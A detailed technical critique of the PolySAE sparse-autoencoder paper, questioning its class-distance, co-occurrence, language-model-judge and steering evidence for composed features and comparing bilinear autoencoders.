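Multiplying every activation in the example by three gives 0, 0, 3 and 3 for the English texts and 3, 3, 6 and 6 for the French ones. The distance rises from 1 to 3, but the feature is no better at detecting French. In the original data, a cut-off at 0.5 accepts all four French texts and two English ones, for an F1 of 80. After the change, a cut-off at 1.5 accepts the same six texts, so the F1 is unchanged. Refitting a logistic regression moves the cut-off this way, as long as its training doesn't penalise large weights.

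The scale of an SAE's activations is largely arbitrary. In an ordinary SAE, multiplying the encoder matrix and its bias by 3 and dividing the decoder matrix by 3 leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The same is true of PolySAE if one multiplies the encoder by 3 and divides $C_1$ by 3, $C_2$ by 9 and $C_3$ by 27. The orthonormal columns of $U$ don't prevent this, because $U$ doesn't change. The active features also stay the same without the rescaling step before feature selection, which is optional in the published algorithm. The reconstruction loss therefore can't determine the scale, and two equivalent PolySAEs could have distances that differ by any factor.

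Ordinary SAE software can make this kind of change. One library, documented by OpenMOSS, can divide the language model's activations by their average length during training and later fold that factor into the SAE's weights. The reconstructions stay the same, but the feature activations change scale. PolySAE's code extends another library, SAELens, and Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists input normalisation as a setting. If both designs used the same setting, it would not favour PolySAE, but it would affect the size of every distance.

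The two decoders could easily end up with different scales, since scale depends on the starting values and on training. In PolySAE, each decoder direction is $C_1$ times a row of $U$. Because the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, the typical length of its rows is at most $\sqrt{d/d_{sae}}$, or about 0.22 for GPT-2 Small. If $C_1$ kept these lengths roughly the same, a feature would need an activation four to five times as large to make the same linear contribution as a feature whose direction has length one.

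This can't be the whole explanation, because $C_1$ can lengthen the directions during training. The same reasoning predicts the largest effect for GPT-2 Small, but that model has the smallest increases. Comparing the lengths of the trained decoder directions would show how much the scales differ.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that an SAE feature's activation depends on the length of the language model's activation vector as well as on how well the vector aligns with the feature. If French texts produced longer vectors than English ones, many features would have different distributions on the two classes even if they detected nothing about French. This affects both designs, but a larger activation scale would also magnify the resulting distances.

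### What exactly did the distance measure?

The PolySAE paper gives no formula for the distance and doesn't mention normalising the features. It also doesn't specify whether the distance is for the single feature the probe selected, an average over all features, or a joint distance between whole codes. The public code should show which, but the published figures alone aren't enough to determine how much of the increase comes from better separation and how much from larger scale.

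The small distances suggest an average over all features. Only 64 of the 16,384 features are active on each token, so averaging over the whole dictionary divides a typical active value by 256. An activation of 3 becomes about 0.012, which is similar to the distances for GPT-2 Small. A single feature chosen because it differs greatly between classes would normally have a much larger distance, unless its activations were tiny.

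If the distance is an average over features, most of those features have little to do with the label. They still add to the distance, because each feature's distance can't be negative and two finite samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. Larger activations would increase their contribution as well as the contribution of the features that are related to the label.

### Signs of a scale difference

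The distance between classes can vary widely across SAEs without product terms, even when their F1 is almost the same. On Gemma-2-2B, the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs have F1 scores of 60.7 and 61.0 on news topics, but their distances are 7.2 and 0.8. Few of PolySAE's increases are as large as this ninefold difference.

The increases are also suspiciously even across tasks. If PolySAE's activations were simply larger by a constant factor, the distances for all six tasks would rise by that factor. With TopK, the distances did rise by nearly the same factor on all six. Each cell below gives the smallest and largest ratio among the tasks.

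| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.9–2.4 | 1.9–2.4 | 2.3–3.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.3–3.5 | 4.3–14.7 | 3.0–4.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.5–4.9 | 3.6–8.5 | 3.5–5.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.3–2.6 | 3.4–7.0 | 3.0–4.4 |

For Pythia-410M with TopK, multiplying the ordinary SAE's distances by 3.45 reproduces all six PolySAE distances to within rounding, but the gains in F1 on the same tasks range from 0.6 to 14.4 points. It would be odd for a real improvement in separation to be equally large on every task and yet raise F1 so unevenly, so a difference in scale is the simpler explanation.

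A single scaling factor does not explain the BatchTopK results for Pythia-410M, where the ratio is about 15 for news topics and 4 for programming languages. F1 on news topics also rises by 20 points, so the classes may well be better separated. But F1 on programming languages rises by almost 16 points with a much smaller increase in distance. Individual features may also have changed scale by different amounts, which would produce uneven ratios without any improvement in separation.

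### When the distance rises and F1 falls

In the seven comparisons where PolySAE has a lower F1 than the ordinary SAE, its distance is still at least twice as large.

| Model and sparsifier | Task | F1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Amazon sentiment | 71.1 → 56.4 | 2.8 → 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | Amazon sentiment | 71.8 → 64.5 | 4.4 → 10.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Matryoshka | Amazon sentiment | 63.1 → 58.0 | 0.6 → 2.1 |
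| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | Professions | 69.6 → 64.7 | 7.1 → 16.8 |
| GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK | Amazon product category | 65.1 → 63.2 | 2.9 → 6.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TopK | Language | 97.8 → 96.8 | 1.6 → 7.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | News topics | 61.0 → 60.9 | 0.8 → 3.5 |

The last three drops are too small to mean much, given that Chanin found noise of about 3.5 points in one-feature probing. The other four drops range from 4.9 to 14.7 points, but a score on one task is probably noisier than an average over several.

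Koromilas and colleagues present the distance between classes as confirmation of the probing results, but it can't confirm much because it rises in every comparison, even where F1 falls by almost 15 points. A lower F1 doesn't prove that the classes moved closer together, since F1 also depends on how readily a probe assigns the label. The two measures also don't have to agree if the probe uses one feature and the distance covers them all.

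### Measures that ignore scale

A simple correction is to divide the distance by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely the activations vary within the two classes:

$$\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\sqrt{(s_P^2+s_Q^2)/2}}$$

Here $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the standard deviations for the two classes. Multiplying all activations by three triples both the distance and the denominator, so their ratio stays the same.

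Another option is AUROC, which probing studies often call AUC. For a single feature, it is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

The table shows all three measures for the original example, its tripled version, and a feature that is very active on one French text and inactive on all other texts.

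| Without the label | With the label | Distance | Distance over pooled standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The last feature has three times the distance of the first, but it misses three of the four French texts and does much worse on both scale-free measures. A few very strong activations can thus raise the distance while making a feature a worse detector, even without a general change of scale.

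Both alternatives have weaknesses. One extreme activation can inflate the standard deviation, and a feature that is almost always zero may have a standard deviation so small that the ratio becomes unstable. AUROC is 1 whenever every text with the label ranks above every text without it, however narrow or wide the gap between them. It would also miss the earlier case where the means are equal and only the spread differs. Reporting both measures would cover most of these weaknesses.

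A third option keeps the Wasserstein distance but puts activations in common units by multiplying each one by the length of its feature's decoder direction. The result is the size of the feature's linear contribution to the reconstruction, which stays the same if the encoder is scaled up and the decoder is scaled down by the same factor. For PolySAE, this would leave out the product terms, but it would still make the two sets of distances far easier to compare.

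All three corrections would work on the SAEs that Koromilas and colleagues have already trained. SAEBench also includes a scale-free test, targeted probe perturbation, which trains a probe for each class, switches off the features most relevant to one class, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. But at its standard settings the test failed several of Chanin's reliability checks, and he advises against using it to evaluate SAEs.

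## Do the learned pairs and triples stand for composed meanings?

Probing scores and class distances concern single features, so they can't show whether a product such as "star" times "coffee" has its own meaning. Koromilas and colleagues test this on GPT-2 Small with a co-occurrence test, a set of examples, scores from a language model judge, and a steering experiment. The results show that many pairs of PolySAE features make sense together, and that the features' ordinary decoder directions can steer the model towards related words. But none of the tests measures where a product term points, so it remains open whether the products represent composed meanings.

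### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

If a decoder gave its largest product terms to the features that occur together most often, it might only be recording frequency. To test for this, Koromilas and colleagues define an interaction strength for each pair of features. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$B_{ij} = |\lambda_2|\,\Big\|\sum_{r=1}^{R_2} U_{ir}U_{jr}\,c_r\Big\|$$

This is the length of column $(i,j)$ of the pair dictionary, scaled by $\lambda_2$. The published formula uses $\lambda_2$ itself, but its absolute value is presumably intended, because $\lambda_2$ starts at −0.5 and every strength would be negative if it stayed below zero.

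They ran a TopK PolySAE and an ordinary TopK SAE on a million web documents and kept the 10,000 features with the largest total activation, which form about 50 million pairs. For each pair, they counted the tokens on which both features were active. The correlation between this count and $B_{ij}$ was only 0.06. An ordinary SAE has no $B_{ij}$, so they used the covariance of its activations instead:

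$$\mathrm{Cov}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_iz_j] - \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$$

Its correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82. They conclude that PolySAE allocates its interactions according to compositional structure, largely independently of frequency.

The comparison is uneven because $B_{ij}$ comes from the decoder's weights and the covariance comes from activations on text. Covariance depends on co-occurrence almost by definition. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the average product $\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$ equals the share of tokens on which both features are active, times the average product on those tokens. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 3, and both are active on 0.5%. Their covariance is 0.005 × 9 − 0.03², or about 0.044. If they were active together half as often, it would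 fall to about 0.022. $B_{ij}$ would be the same in both cases because its formula contains no activations.

| Measure correlated with co-occurrence | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| From weights | cosine similarity of decoder directions: not reported | $B_{ij}$: 0.06 |
| From activations | covariance: 0.82 | covariance: not reported |

A fair comparison would use figures from the same row. PolySAE's covariance would very probably track co-occurrence too, because the same arithmetic applies to its code. For the ordinary SAE, the correlation between cosine similarity and co-occurrence could well be low. The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* describes an SAE for Gemma 2 27B, a larger Google model, in which the cosine similarity of two features correlated only weakly with the strength of their link in a graph of related features. If the ordinary SAE's weights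 also gave a correlation near 0.06, the contrast between the two designs would disappear.

One could also measure how much each pair contributes on real text. For ordinary SAEs, Costa and Tolooshams use what they call effective interference, the dot product of two decoder directions times $\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$. The corresponding quantity for PolySAE is $2B_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$, the average length of what the pair's product adds to the reconstruction. Both quantities include co-occurrence as a factor, so PolySAE's figure would probably be well above 0.06.

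### What would a low correlation show?

Even without the comparison, a correlation of 0.06 is weak evidence of composition. The correlation would also be close to zero before training, when $U$ is random and can't reflect which features occur together. The trained value rules out a decoder that mostly copies how often features occur together, but not one whose pair strengths are largely arbitrary. Some arbitrariness is likely because all pairs share the same 64 interaction columns. A feature with large weights in those columns will tend to interact strongly with many others, whether or not the combinations mean anything.

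The raw count is also a poor measure of association. Two unrelated features, each active on 10% of tokens, will occur together on about 1% of tokens by chance. Two features that are each active on only 0.1% of tokens, but always together, have a count ten times lower. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom corrected for this in their study of ordinary SAEs, which included layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the layer PolySAE uses. They divided the number of tokens with both features by the number with at least one of them, which gives about 0.05 for the unrelated pair and 1 for the pair that always occurs together. They also compared each pair's count with the count expected if the features were independent. Most features were nearly independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that occurred together more often than chance.

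Features that form a compound should occur together more often than chance, even if both are rare, so it would be worrying if $B_{ij}$ were also unrelated to these corrected measures. A more direct test would match the feature pair for each known compound with a pair that occurs together equally often but has no joint meaning. If PolySAE uses its interactions for composition, $B_{ij}$ should be higher for the compounds.

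### How the examples were chosen

To find examples, Koromilas and colleagues took pairs with a $B_{ij}$ above the 80th percentile and extracted texts in which both features were active on the same token. They named each feature after the tokens that activate it most. They were especially interested in pairs with strong interactions but low co-occurrence, and they used such pairs to build the triples. For each one, they went to the tokens where both features were active and scored every other active feature $k$ by the length of the triple's direction, scaled by $\lambda_3$:

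$$\Gamma_{ijk} = |\lambda_3|\,\Big\|\sum_{r=1}^{R_3} U_{ir}U_{jr}U_{kr}\,g_r\Big\|$$

Here $g_r$ is column $r$ of $C_3$. They removed features for very common words, then kept the remaining feature with the highest score. The paper presents 29 pairs and 17 distinct triples found this way. Six of them show the range.

| PolySAE features | Text, with the relevant token in bold | Feature shown for the ordinary SAE |
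|---|---|---|
| "star" × "coffee, tea" | An article on beer with espresso: **Starbucks** | "Apple, Google" |
| "ers, Workers" × "administration" | School **Administrators** try to do the right thing | "members, ers" |
| "diet, fitness" × "train, rail" | Advice for people who only weight **train** | "training, train" |
| "economic, economy" × "Times, magazine" | A correspondent for the **Economist** | "economics, economist" |
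| "ing, ting" × "stock, market" × "invest, investing" | **Invest**ing.com on Philippine stocks | "ing, training, running" |
| "Army, Navy" × "Israel" × "IDF" | A dinner for supporters of the **IDF** | "Israel, Israeli, Jewish" |

These examples show which features were active, but not what their product added. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero in a trained PolySAE would leave the same features active on the same tokens, apart from any effect of the optional rescaling step, so the table would look the same. Interaction strength affects only which pairs were chosen.

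Clarke and colleagues label features by projecting each feature's decoder direction onto the language model's token embeddings to see which tokens it is related to. The same method would make it easy to inspect the content of a product term, because the direction for "star" times "coffee" is also a list of 768 numbers. If it pointed towards "Starbucks", "brand" or the names of other chains, that would be good evidence for composition, but unrelated words would mean that the pair is just two features that are sometimes active together.

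### From "Starbucks" to "Investing.com"

In the "Starbucks" example, the sentence before the name is already about espresso, so the "coffee" feature may be responding to the topic. The ordinary SAE's feature for "Apple" and "Google" correctly identifies Starbucks as a well-known company, which "star" plus "coffee" could not do according to the original argument. This feature is presented as evidence that a linear model misses the composed meaning, but it is only one of up to 64 active features, and others may represent coffee or the particular company.

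"Administrators" is a more regular case. PolySAE combines a feature for words ending in "-ers" with one for administration, and on the word "photographers" it combines the same "-ers" feature with one for "photos, pictures". Shared interaction directions suit this kind of reuse, but a sum also works best for regularly formed words. "People who do this" plus "administration" already describes administrators well, so it isn't clear what a product would need to add.

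The best evidence for context is the "weight train" example, in which a feature for trains and railways is active on a token about exercise and the fitness feature resolves the ambiguity. But a reader who sees both features can work out the meaning without their product, so an ordinary SAE with the same two features would allow the same reading.

The "Investing.com" triple is weaker evidence of composition than its description suggests. In their summary for lay readers, Koromilas and colleagues explain that "financial investing" emerges from the suffix "-ing" combined with "stock" and "market". But the triple also includes a feature for "invest" and "investing", so one of its three features already represents the combined meaning. Likewise, the third feature in the Israel Defense Forces triple is for "IDF" itself. In both cases, PolySAE has learned a dedicated feature for the whole, although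 product terms were supposed to make such features less necessary.

The comparison with the ordinary SAE isn't consistent either. In the appendix tables for pairs, Koromilas and colleagues filter out the ordinary SAE's most frequent features. In the tables for triples, they often list a feature for words such as "the" and "of" as the ordinary SAE's response, even though they removed such features when choosing the third PolySAE feature. Some of the contrast between PolySAE and the ordinary SAE may therefore come from the filtering.

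Combinations of features can also be meaningful in an ordinary SAE. Clarke and colleagues found one feature for "some of" and another for "all of" in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. When both are active, the text ranges from "many of" to "almost all of", depending on their relative strength. The combination has a predictable meaning even though the decoder only adds the two directions. The researchers also found features for different senses of "how" that are active together when the sense is ambiguous. So, besides the reason PolySAE assumes, features can be active on the same token because their meanings combine additively or because the language model still represents more than one possible meaning.

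### The language-model judge

A few dozen selected examples can't show how common interpretable pairs are, so Koromilas and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Of the 50 million candidate pairs, they considered the interaction strength of 292,361 non-negligible. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of these on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8,550 (12%) received more than 0.9. From this they infer that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to those in its linear dictionary.

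For each pair, the judge receives the tokens that most activate feature $i$, the tokens that most activate feature $j$, and one or more sentences in which both are active. It scores how strongly each sentence matches "the composite concept implied by features i and j". The prompt doesn't specify that concept, so the judge must infer it from the two token lists.

All the sentences come from places where both features are active, so a high score is possible without any composition. For example, if one feature is for guns and the other is for cars, a judge could reasonably say that "police found a gun in the car" matches a composite of "gun" and "car" very well. But the sentence mentions two separate things, and its meaning is the ordinary sum of its parts. The judge is not asked whether the combination means more than that, or told about the product term, so the judge would give the same answers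 if the decoder had no such term.

The usual test for single features includes sentences that should not match. Karvonen and colleagues first have GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. A judge reads the explanation and 14 other texts, four from the feature's active range and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) adds that the judge sees these texts without highlighting and may answer that none match. The score is the share of the 14 texts classified correctly. Always answering "none" would score about 71%, so a good score needs to be well above that. An explanation that fits every text scores badly. The PolySAE test does not penalise a judge for approving every sentence.

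### Controls for the judge

Koromilas and colleagues report no control with random pairs. The most useful control would be co-active pairs with almost no interaction strength, matched to the 70,000 for how often they occur together. If only 2% of those passed 0.9, interaction strength would be a good guide to meaningful combinations. If about 12% passed, the scores would only show that features active on the same token tend to be related. A similar set of pairs from the ordinary SAE would show whether PolySAE has more meaningful combinations.

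An easier control would keep the sentences and replace the tokens for one feature with those of an unrelated feature. Chen (2026) used this kind of control in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, where a commercial model predicted the activations of 49 GPT-2 Small features from their explanations. The correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the model was clearly using them. On a public collection of evaluation data, however, a rule that does not use the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. The rule only checks whether the middle token is marked, which depends on how the software builds the examples. Chen recommends reporting the result of the best such rule beside every score. In the PolySAE test, the equivalent rule is to answer "yes" every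 time, which would get a perfect score.

An SAE can score high on interpretability without being fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. A similar test for PolySAE would leave its 64 interaction columns random. If that model also produced thousands of highly rated pairs, little of PolySAE's result could be attributed to its learned interactions.

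A forced choice would make the judge's task harder. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a judge reads a description of a feature and picks the matching set of texts from three. Three graduate students also did this task for 100 features, and the results supported using a language model in place of human annotators. For PolySAE, the judge could read a description of a pair's joint meaning and choose between sentences for that pair and sentences for two other pairs that share one of its features. A judge that guessed, or that relied only on the shared feature (such as "coffee"), would be right a third of the time.

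The figure of 8,550 is also hard to interpret as a number of concepts. Koromilas and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 70,000 pairs or how they combined the scores when a pair had several sentences. If they started with the strongest interactions, the remaining 222,000 pairs may have a lower success rate. Many pairs could also express nearly the same concept, since SAEs often split one meaning into several features. And a small number of features can form many pairs, and 766 are enough to form all 292,361. A count of distinct joint meanings that the linear dictionary lacks would be more informative.

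### Steering with two features

Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations while it generates text. It can show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, which the other three tests can't. Koromilas and colleagues took 27 concepts from their own examples and wrote 12 prompts for each, such as "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the". For the pair "Canada" and "oil", the target is "Keystone". They then added the vector

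$$\alpha\,(d_i + d_j)$$

to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small at every token position. Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the decoder directions of the two features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They measured the rank of the target token in the model's next-token predictions, where 1 means that the model considers it the most likely.

With PolySAE's directions, the target's rank improved in 230 of the 324 cases, got worse in 3 and stayed the same in 91. The average rank was better than with no steering for all 27 concepts, and better than with ordinary SAE steering for 21. If neither design had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 0.6% of experiments. The average improvement over the ordinary SAE was 41.5 places, but a few prompts with large changes could account for much of that. In this average, a move from rank 900 to 800 counts a hundred times as much as a move from rank 2 to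 1, although the second affects what the model writes far more.

The steering vector is the sum of two first-order directions, as it would be with an ordinary SAE, and contains no product term. The abstract of the PolySAE paper nevertheless concludes that "the learned interaction directions" steer the model, and Koromilas and colleagues tell lay readers that "learned combinations" do. The experiment instead supports the claim that PolySAE's linear features are better for steering than the ordinary SAE's, at least for these concepts. As with the probing scores, the product terms may have helped indirectly, but so may the other changes to the decoder.

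The result also fits poorly with the argument for product terms, which is that a sum of features can't distinguish a compound from its parts. Here, adding "Canada" and "oil" is enough to make GPT-2 write "Keystone XL". Either the sum already points towards the compound, or the model's later layers compute it from the two parts. In both cases, steering works without the decoder combining them.

Testing the interaction directions would require changing only the steering vector. One could add the pair's product direction $\lambda_2B_{(i,j)}$ alone, the sum of the two features alone, and both together, with all three vectors scaled to the same length. The product direction of an unrelated pair would be the control. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study that used random pairs as controls to see whether steering with related features has a different effect. If the product direction for "Canada"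 and "oil" raised "Keystone" more than random product directions did, it would be the first direct evidence that the interaction term has a composed meaning.

### Was the steering comparison fair?

The concepts come from examples chosen because PolySAE has two suitable features for them and the ordinary SAE's response looked worse, so the comparison favors PolySAE from the start. The ordinary SAE also has its own dictionary, and the paper doesn't describe how its features were matched to PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil". In the eight cases that the appendix lists separately, steering with the ordinary SAE gave the same continuation as no steering. Poorly matched features or a steering vector that was too weak could explain this.

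The strength of the push depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of the decoder directions, and the paper reports neither. PolySAE's larger activations suggest that its directions may be shorter, which would put it at a disadvantage if both designs used the same $\alpha$. Comparing the two designs at equal vector length over a range of strengths would remove this uncertainty.

Some of the targets are surprising too. Four pairs appear in the examples with two different targets each. The suffix "-ers" with "administration" has the targets "faculty" and "regulatory", but not "administrators", the word that first illustrated the pair. "Shooting" with "focus" has the target "product" for a continuation about a new Galaxy phone. If Koromilas and colleagues fixed a target for each prompt in advance, these choices would only make the test harder to interpret, but if they chose any targets after reading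 PolySAE's output, the test would favour PolySAE.

Checking for a single target word can also miss a partial success. On the pipeline prompt, the unsteered model wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the ordinary SAE changed this to the Trans Mountain pipeline. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so both SAEs moved the text towards Canada and oil. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has a judge rate how fully generated text expresses a concept, from 0 to 2. Under such a rating, related continuations would get credit. A fairer experiment would use this kind of rating, take compounds from an outside list, and choose the best pair of features separately for each SAE.

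### Alignment with the concept's direction

To check the steering result, Koromilas and colleagues estimated a direction for each concept without using an SAE. They collected 20 sentences that contain the concept and 20 that don't, averaged GPT-2's layer-8 activations at the target token within each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They cite *AxBench* as evidence that this difference-in-means method is effective. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and $d_i + d_j$. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

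The average cosine was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the ordinary SAE. Both are far above the absolute cosine of about 0.04 that is typical for two random directions in 768 dimensions. PolySAE was better on 11 concepts and the ordinary SAE on 2, with 14 ties. The ordinary SAE's results also varied more, with a spread of 0.158 compared with 0.093 for PolySAE. This pattern would make sense if the two designs were about equally good for most concepts and the ordinary SAE had badly matched features for a few.

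Alignment doesn't show that an SAE activates the features on the right text. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a decoder direction can be correct while the encoder almost never activates the feature, because other features rank higher and fill the top $K$. Both features are active in PolySAE's example texts, but the PolySAE paper doesn't report how often they are active on other occurrences of the same compound.

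The concept directions could also test the product terms. The sum of the two features has a cosine of 0.372 with the concept direction, so it accounts for only about 14% of that direction's squared length. Part of the rest is noise from using so few sentences, and some may come from giving the two features equal weight. But if "star" times "coffee" adds a meaning that neither feature has, $\lambda_2B_{(i,j)}$ should point towards the component of the "Starbucks" direction that is perpendicular to the plane of "star" and "coffee". This test would need no further training, because the trained SAEs and the 27 concept directions already exist.

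## What other designs capture interactions or composed features?

PolySAE multiplies features in the decoder. Other designs put the product in the encoder or the activation function, and some methods leave the SAE unchanged and look for interactions after training. Bilinear autoencoders find structures that no single direction can describe, but their developers have not yet tested them with probes or interventions. KronSAE reduces absorption and the compute its encoder needs, though the parts it combines are often vague. A rival explanation for what linear SAEs miss is that some concepts, such as the days of the week, occupy a curve or a plane instead of a single direction. An SAE can describe these concepts badly even when no concepts interact.

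### Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct products

An ordinary SAE feature measures an activation vector along one direction, whereas a bilinear feature multiplies two such measurements. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, define it as

$$f_i(x) = (l_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x)$$

where $l_i$ and $r_i$ are learned directions. The idea comes from gated linear units, a type of network layer in which one projection of the input scales another. With such features, the encoder can respond directly to a combination, whereas PolySAE's linear encoder has to detect each part separately.

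Reversing the sign of $x$ leaves every bilinear feature unchanged, so no decoder could fully recover $x$ from these features. The autoencoder instead reconstructs the matrix $X = xx^\top$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the product $x_ax_b$. Replacing $x$ with $X$ is called a lift. Any purely quadratic function of $x$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $X$, so the autoencoder is linear in $X$ even though it is quadratic in $x$.

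For $x = (2, 3)$, the table has the rows (4, 6) and (6, 9). A feature with $l = r = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$ has the value ½ × (4 + 6 + 6 + 9) = 12.5. The worked example for PolySAE has the same number, but 2 and 3 were the activations of "star" and "coffee" there, whereas here they are entries of the language model's activation vector, which rarely have a meaning of their own. Because the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder, this feature alone reconstructs every entry of the table as 6.25. The squared error is 12.75, or 7.5% of the table's squared length of 169.

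In a real model the table is large. Activation vectors in Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), a small language model from Alibaba, have 1,024 entries, so $X$ has over a million. Training avoids building it by expanding the squared error:

$$\|\hat X - X\|^2 = z^\top K z - 2\|z\|^2 + \|x\|^4$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature values, and $K$ contains the overlap between the weight tables of each pair of features. In the example, the formula gives 156.25 − 312.5 + 169 = 12.75, as before. This kernel trick makes training feasible, but its compute grows with the square of the dictionary width. With 8,192 features, $K$ has 67 million entries, and with 65,536 features it would have 4.3 billion.

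The lifted target makes the result harder to use. The reconstructed table usually isn't the table of products of any single vector, so it can't go straight back into the language model. One would first have to find the best-fitting vector and choose its sign. PolySAE returns an ordinary activation vector, so tests such as loss recovery are straightforward.

A bilinear autoencoder's squared measurements lose the sign, which Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) see as an advantage in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. If a language model stores one concept along both a direction and its opposite, an ordinary SAE needs two features for it and a bilinear autoencoder needs one. But opposite directions can also hold two different concepts, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two features in a single dimension, and squaring would merge them.

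To keep features selective, both papers penalise a measure called Hoyer density. For one feature's values on the $n$ tokens of a batch, it is

$$\frac{\|z_i\|_1/\|z_i\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

where $\|z_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|z_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The measure is 0 if the feature is active on one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Multiplying all its values by a constant changes nothing, so the penalty doesn't push activations towards zero as the penalty in early SAEs did. The 2026 version first subtracts a learned offset. Unlike TopK, neither version sets a fixed number of active features.

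### Which shapes can a quadratic feature detect?

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions of the design, which differ in how complicated the quadratic function of one feature may be.

| Version | What one feature measures | Boundary of the region with high values |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | A squared projection onto one direction | Two parallel planes on either side of the origin |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few squared projections | An ellipsoid or hyperboloid in a few dimensions |
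| Quadratic | Any weighted sum of products of entries | Any such surface, in up to all dimensions |

The composite version is the closest of the three to the idea behind "Starbucks". Its 8,192 composites share one set of 16,384 base elements. Training keeps only 0.1% of the possible links between the two, or about 16 per composite, so the parts of each composite are explicit in the weights. Adding ordinary SAE features in this way has no benefit, since the sum of two directions is just another direction.

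Dooms and colleagues describe the sum of two squares as a detector for two directions together, and the difference as a detector for one without the other. The sum is closer to "or" than to "and". If an activation has projections of 3 and 0 onto the two directions, the sum of squares is 9, but with projections of 2 and 2 it is only 8. A product behaves more like "and", giving 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. A product of two projections $u$ and $v$ is also a difference of squares:

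$$uv = \tfrac14\big[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2\big]$$

The separate $l_i$ and $r_i$ in the original bilinear feature therefore already allow for conjunctions. However, the product is also positive when both projections are negative, so "neither" can give the same value as "both".

A composite can also cover a whole curved concept. Dooms and colleagues say that two perpendicular directions are enough for a circle and three for a sphere. But the feature's value doesn't give the position on the circle. If the days of the week lie on a circle around the origin, a feature that covers it evenly has the same value for Monday and Thursday. To show positions, Dooms and colleagues' online viewer has to project the original activations onto the feature's directions. The feature also reconstructs only half of the squared length of the table of products in the circle's plane, so other features have to supply the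 rest.

They also prove that quadratic features are far more selective than linear ones. For random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, a squared projection exceeds ½ about $10^{56}$ times less often than an ordinary projection does. This difference depends on using the same cut-off for both, which is much stricter for the square because the projection itself must be above 0.71 or below −0.71. With a cut-off of ¼ for the square, the quadratic feature would be active exactly twice as often as the linear one.

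### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). Reconstruction error was highest for the atomic version, lower for the composite and lowest for the quadratic. Gemma-3-1B showed the same pattern. On Llama-3.2-1B, reconstruction was much worse for both the bilinear autoencoders and an ordinary SAE. They attribute this to the model's activation vector being twice as long, which makes the table of products four times as large, while the number of features stayed the same.

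They interpret the ordering as evidence that concepts extend over many more dimensions than they strictly need. The ordering alone is weak evidence for this, because a more flexible version should fit at least as well. The full quadratic version reconstructed better than the composite version, but it also has about 134 million mixing weights, a thousand times as many.

The comparison with an ordinary TopK SAE is more informative. Rebuilding $xx^\top$ is harder than rebuilding $x$, so Dooms and colleagues convert the SAE's error on $x$ to the equivalent error on $xx^\top$, which roughly doubles it when it is small. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders have lower error on most layers. The comparison is still not quite fair, because the SAE could use only 32 features per token, while the bilinear autoencoders had no such limit, and the SAE was not trained to rebuild $xx^\top$.

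In layer 18, five dimensions account for most of what a typical composite feature measures, but features in the quadratic version nearly always use many more, so low-dimensional structure appears only when the design requires it. That structure may still describe the language model correctly, but its frequency among composite features can't be used to estimate how common it is in the model.

The examples in the viewer are often convincing. One feature places occurrences of "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. These are differences within a single concept, and few of the published examples resemble a concept composed of two others. Dooms and colleagues also selected the examples by hand.

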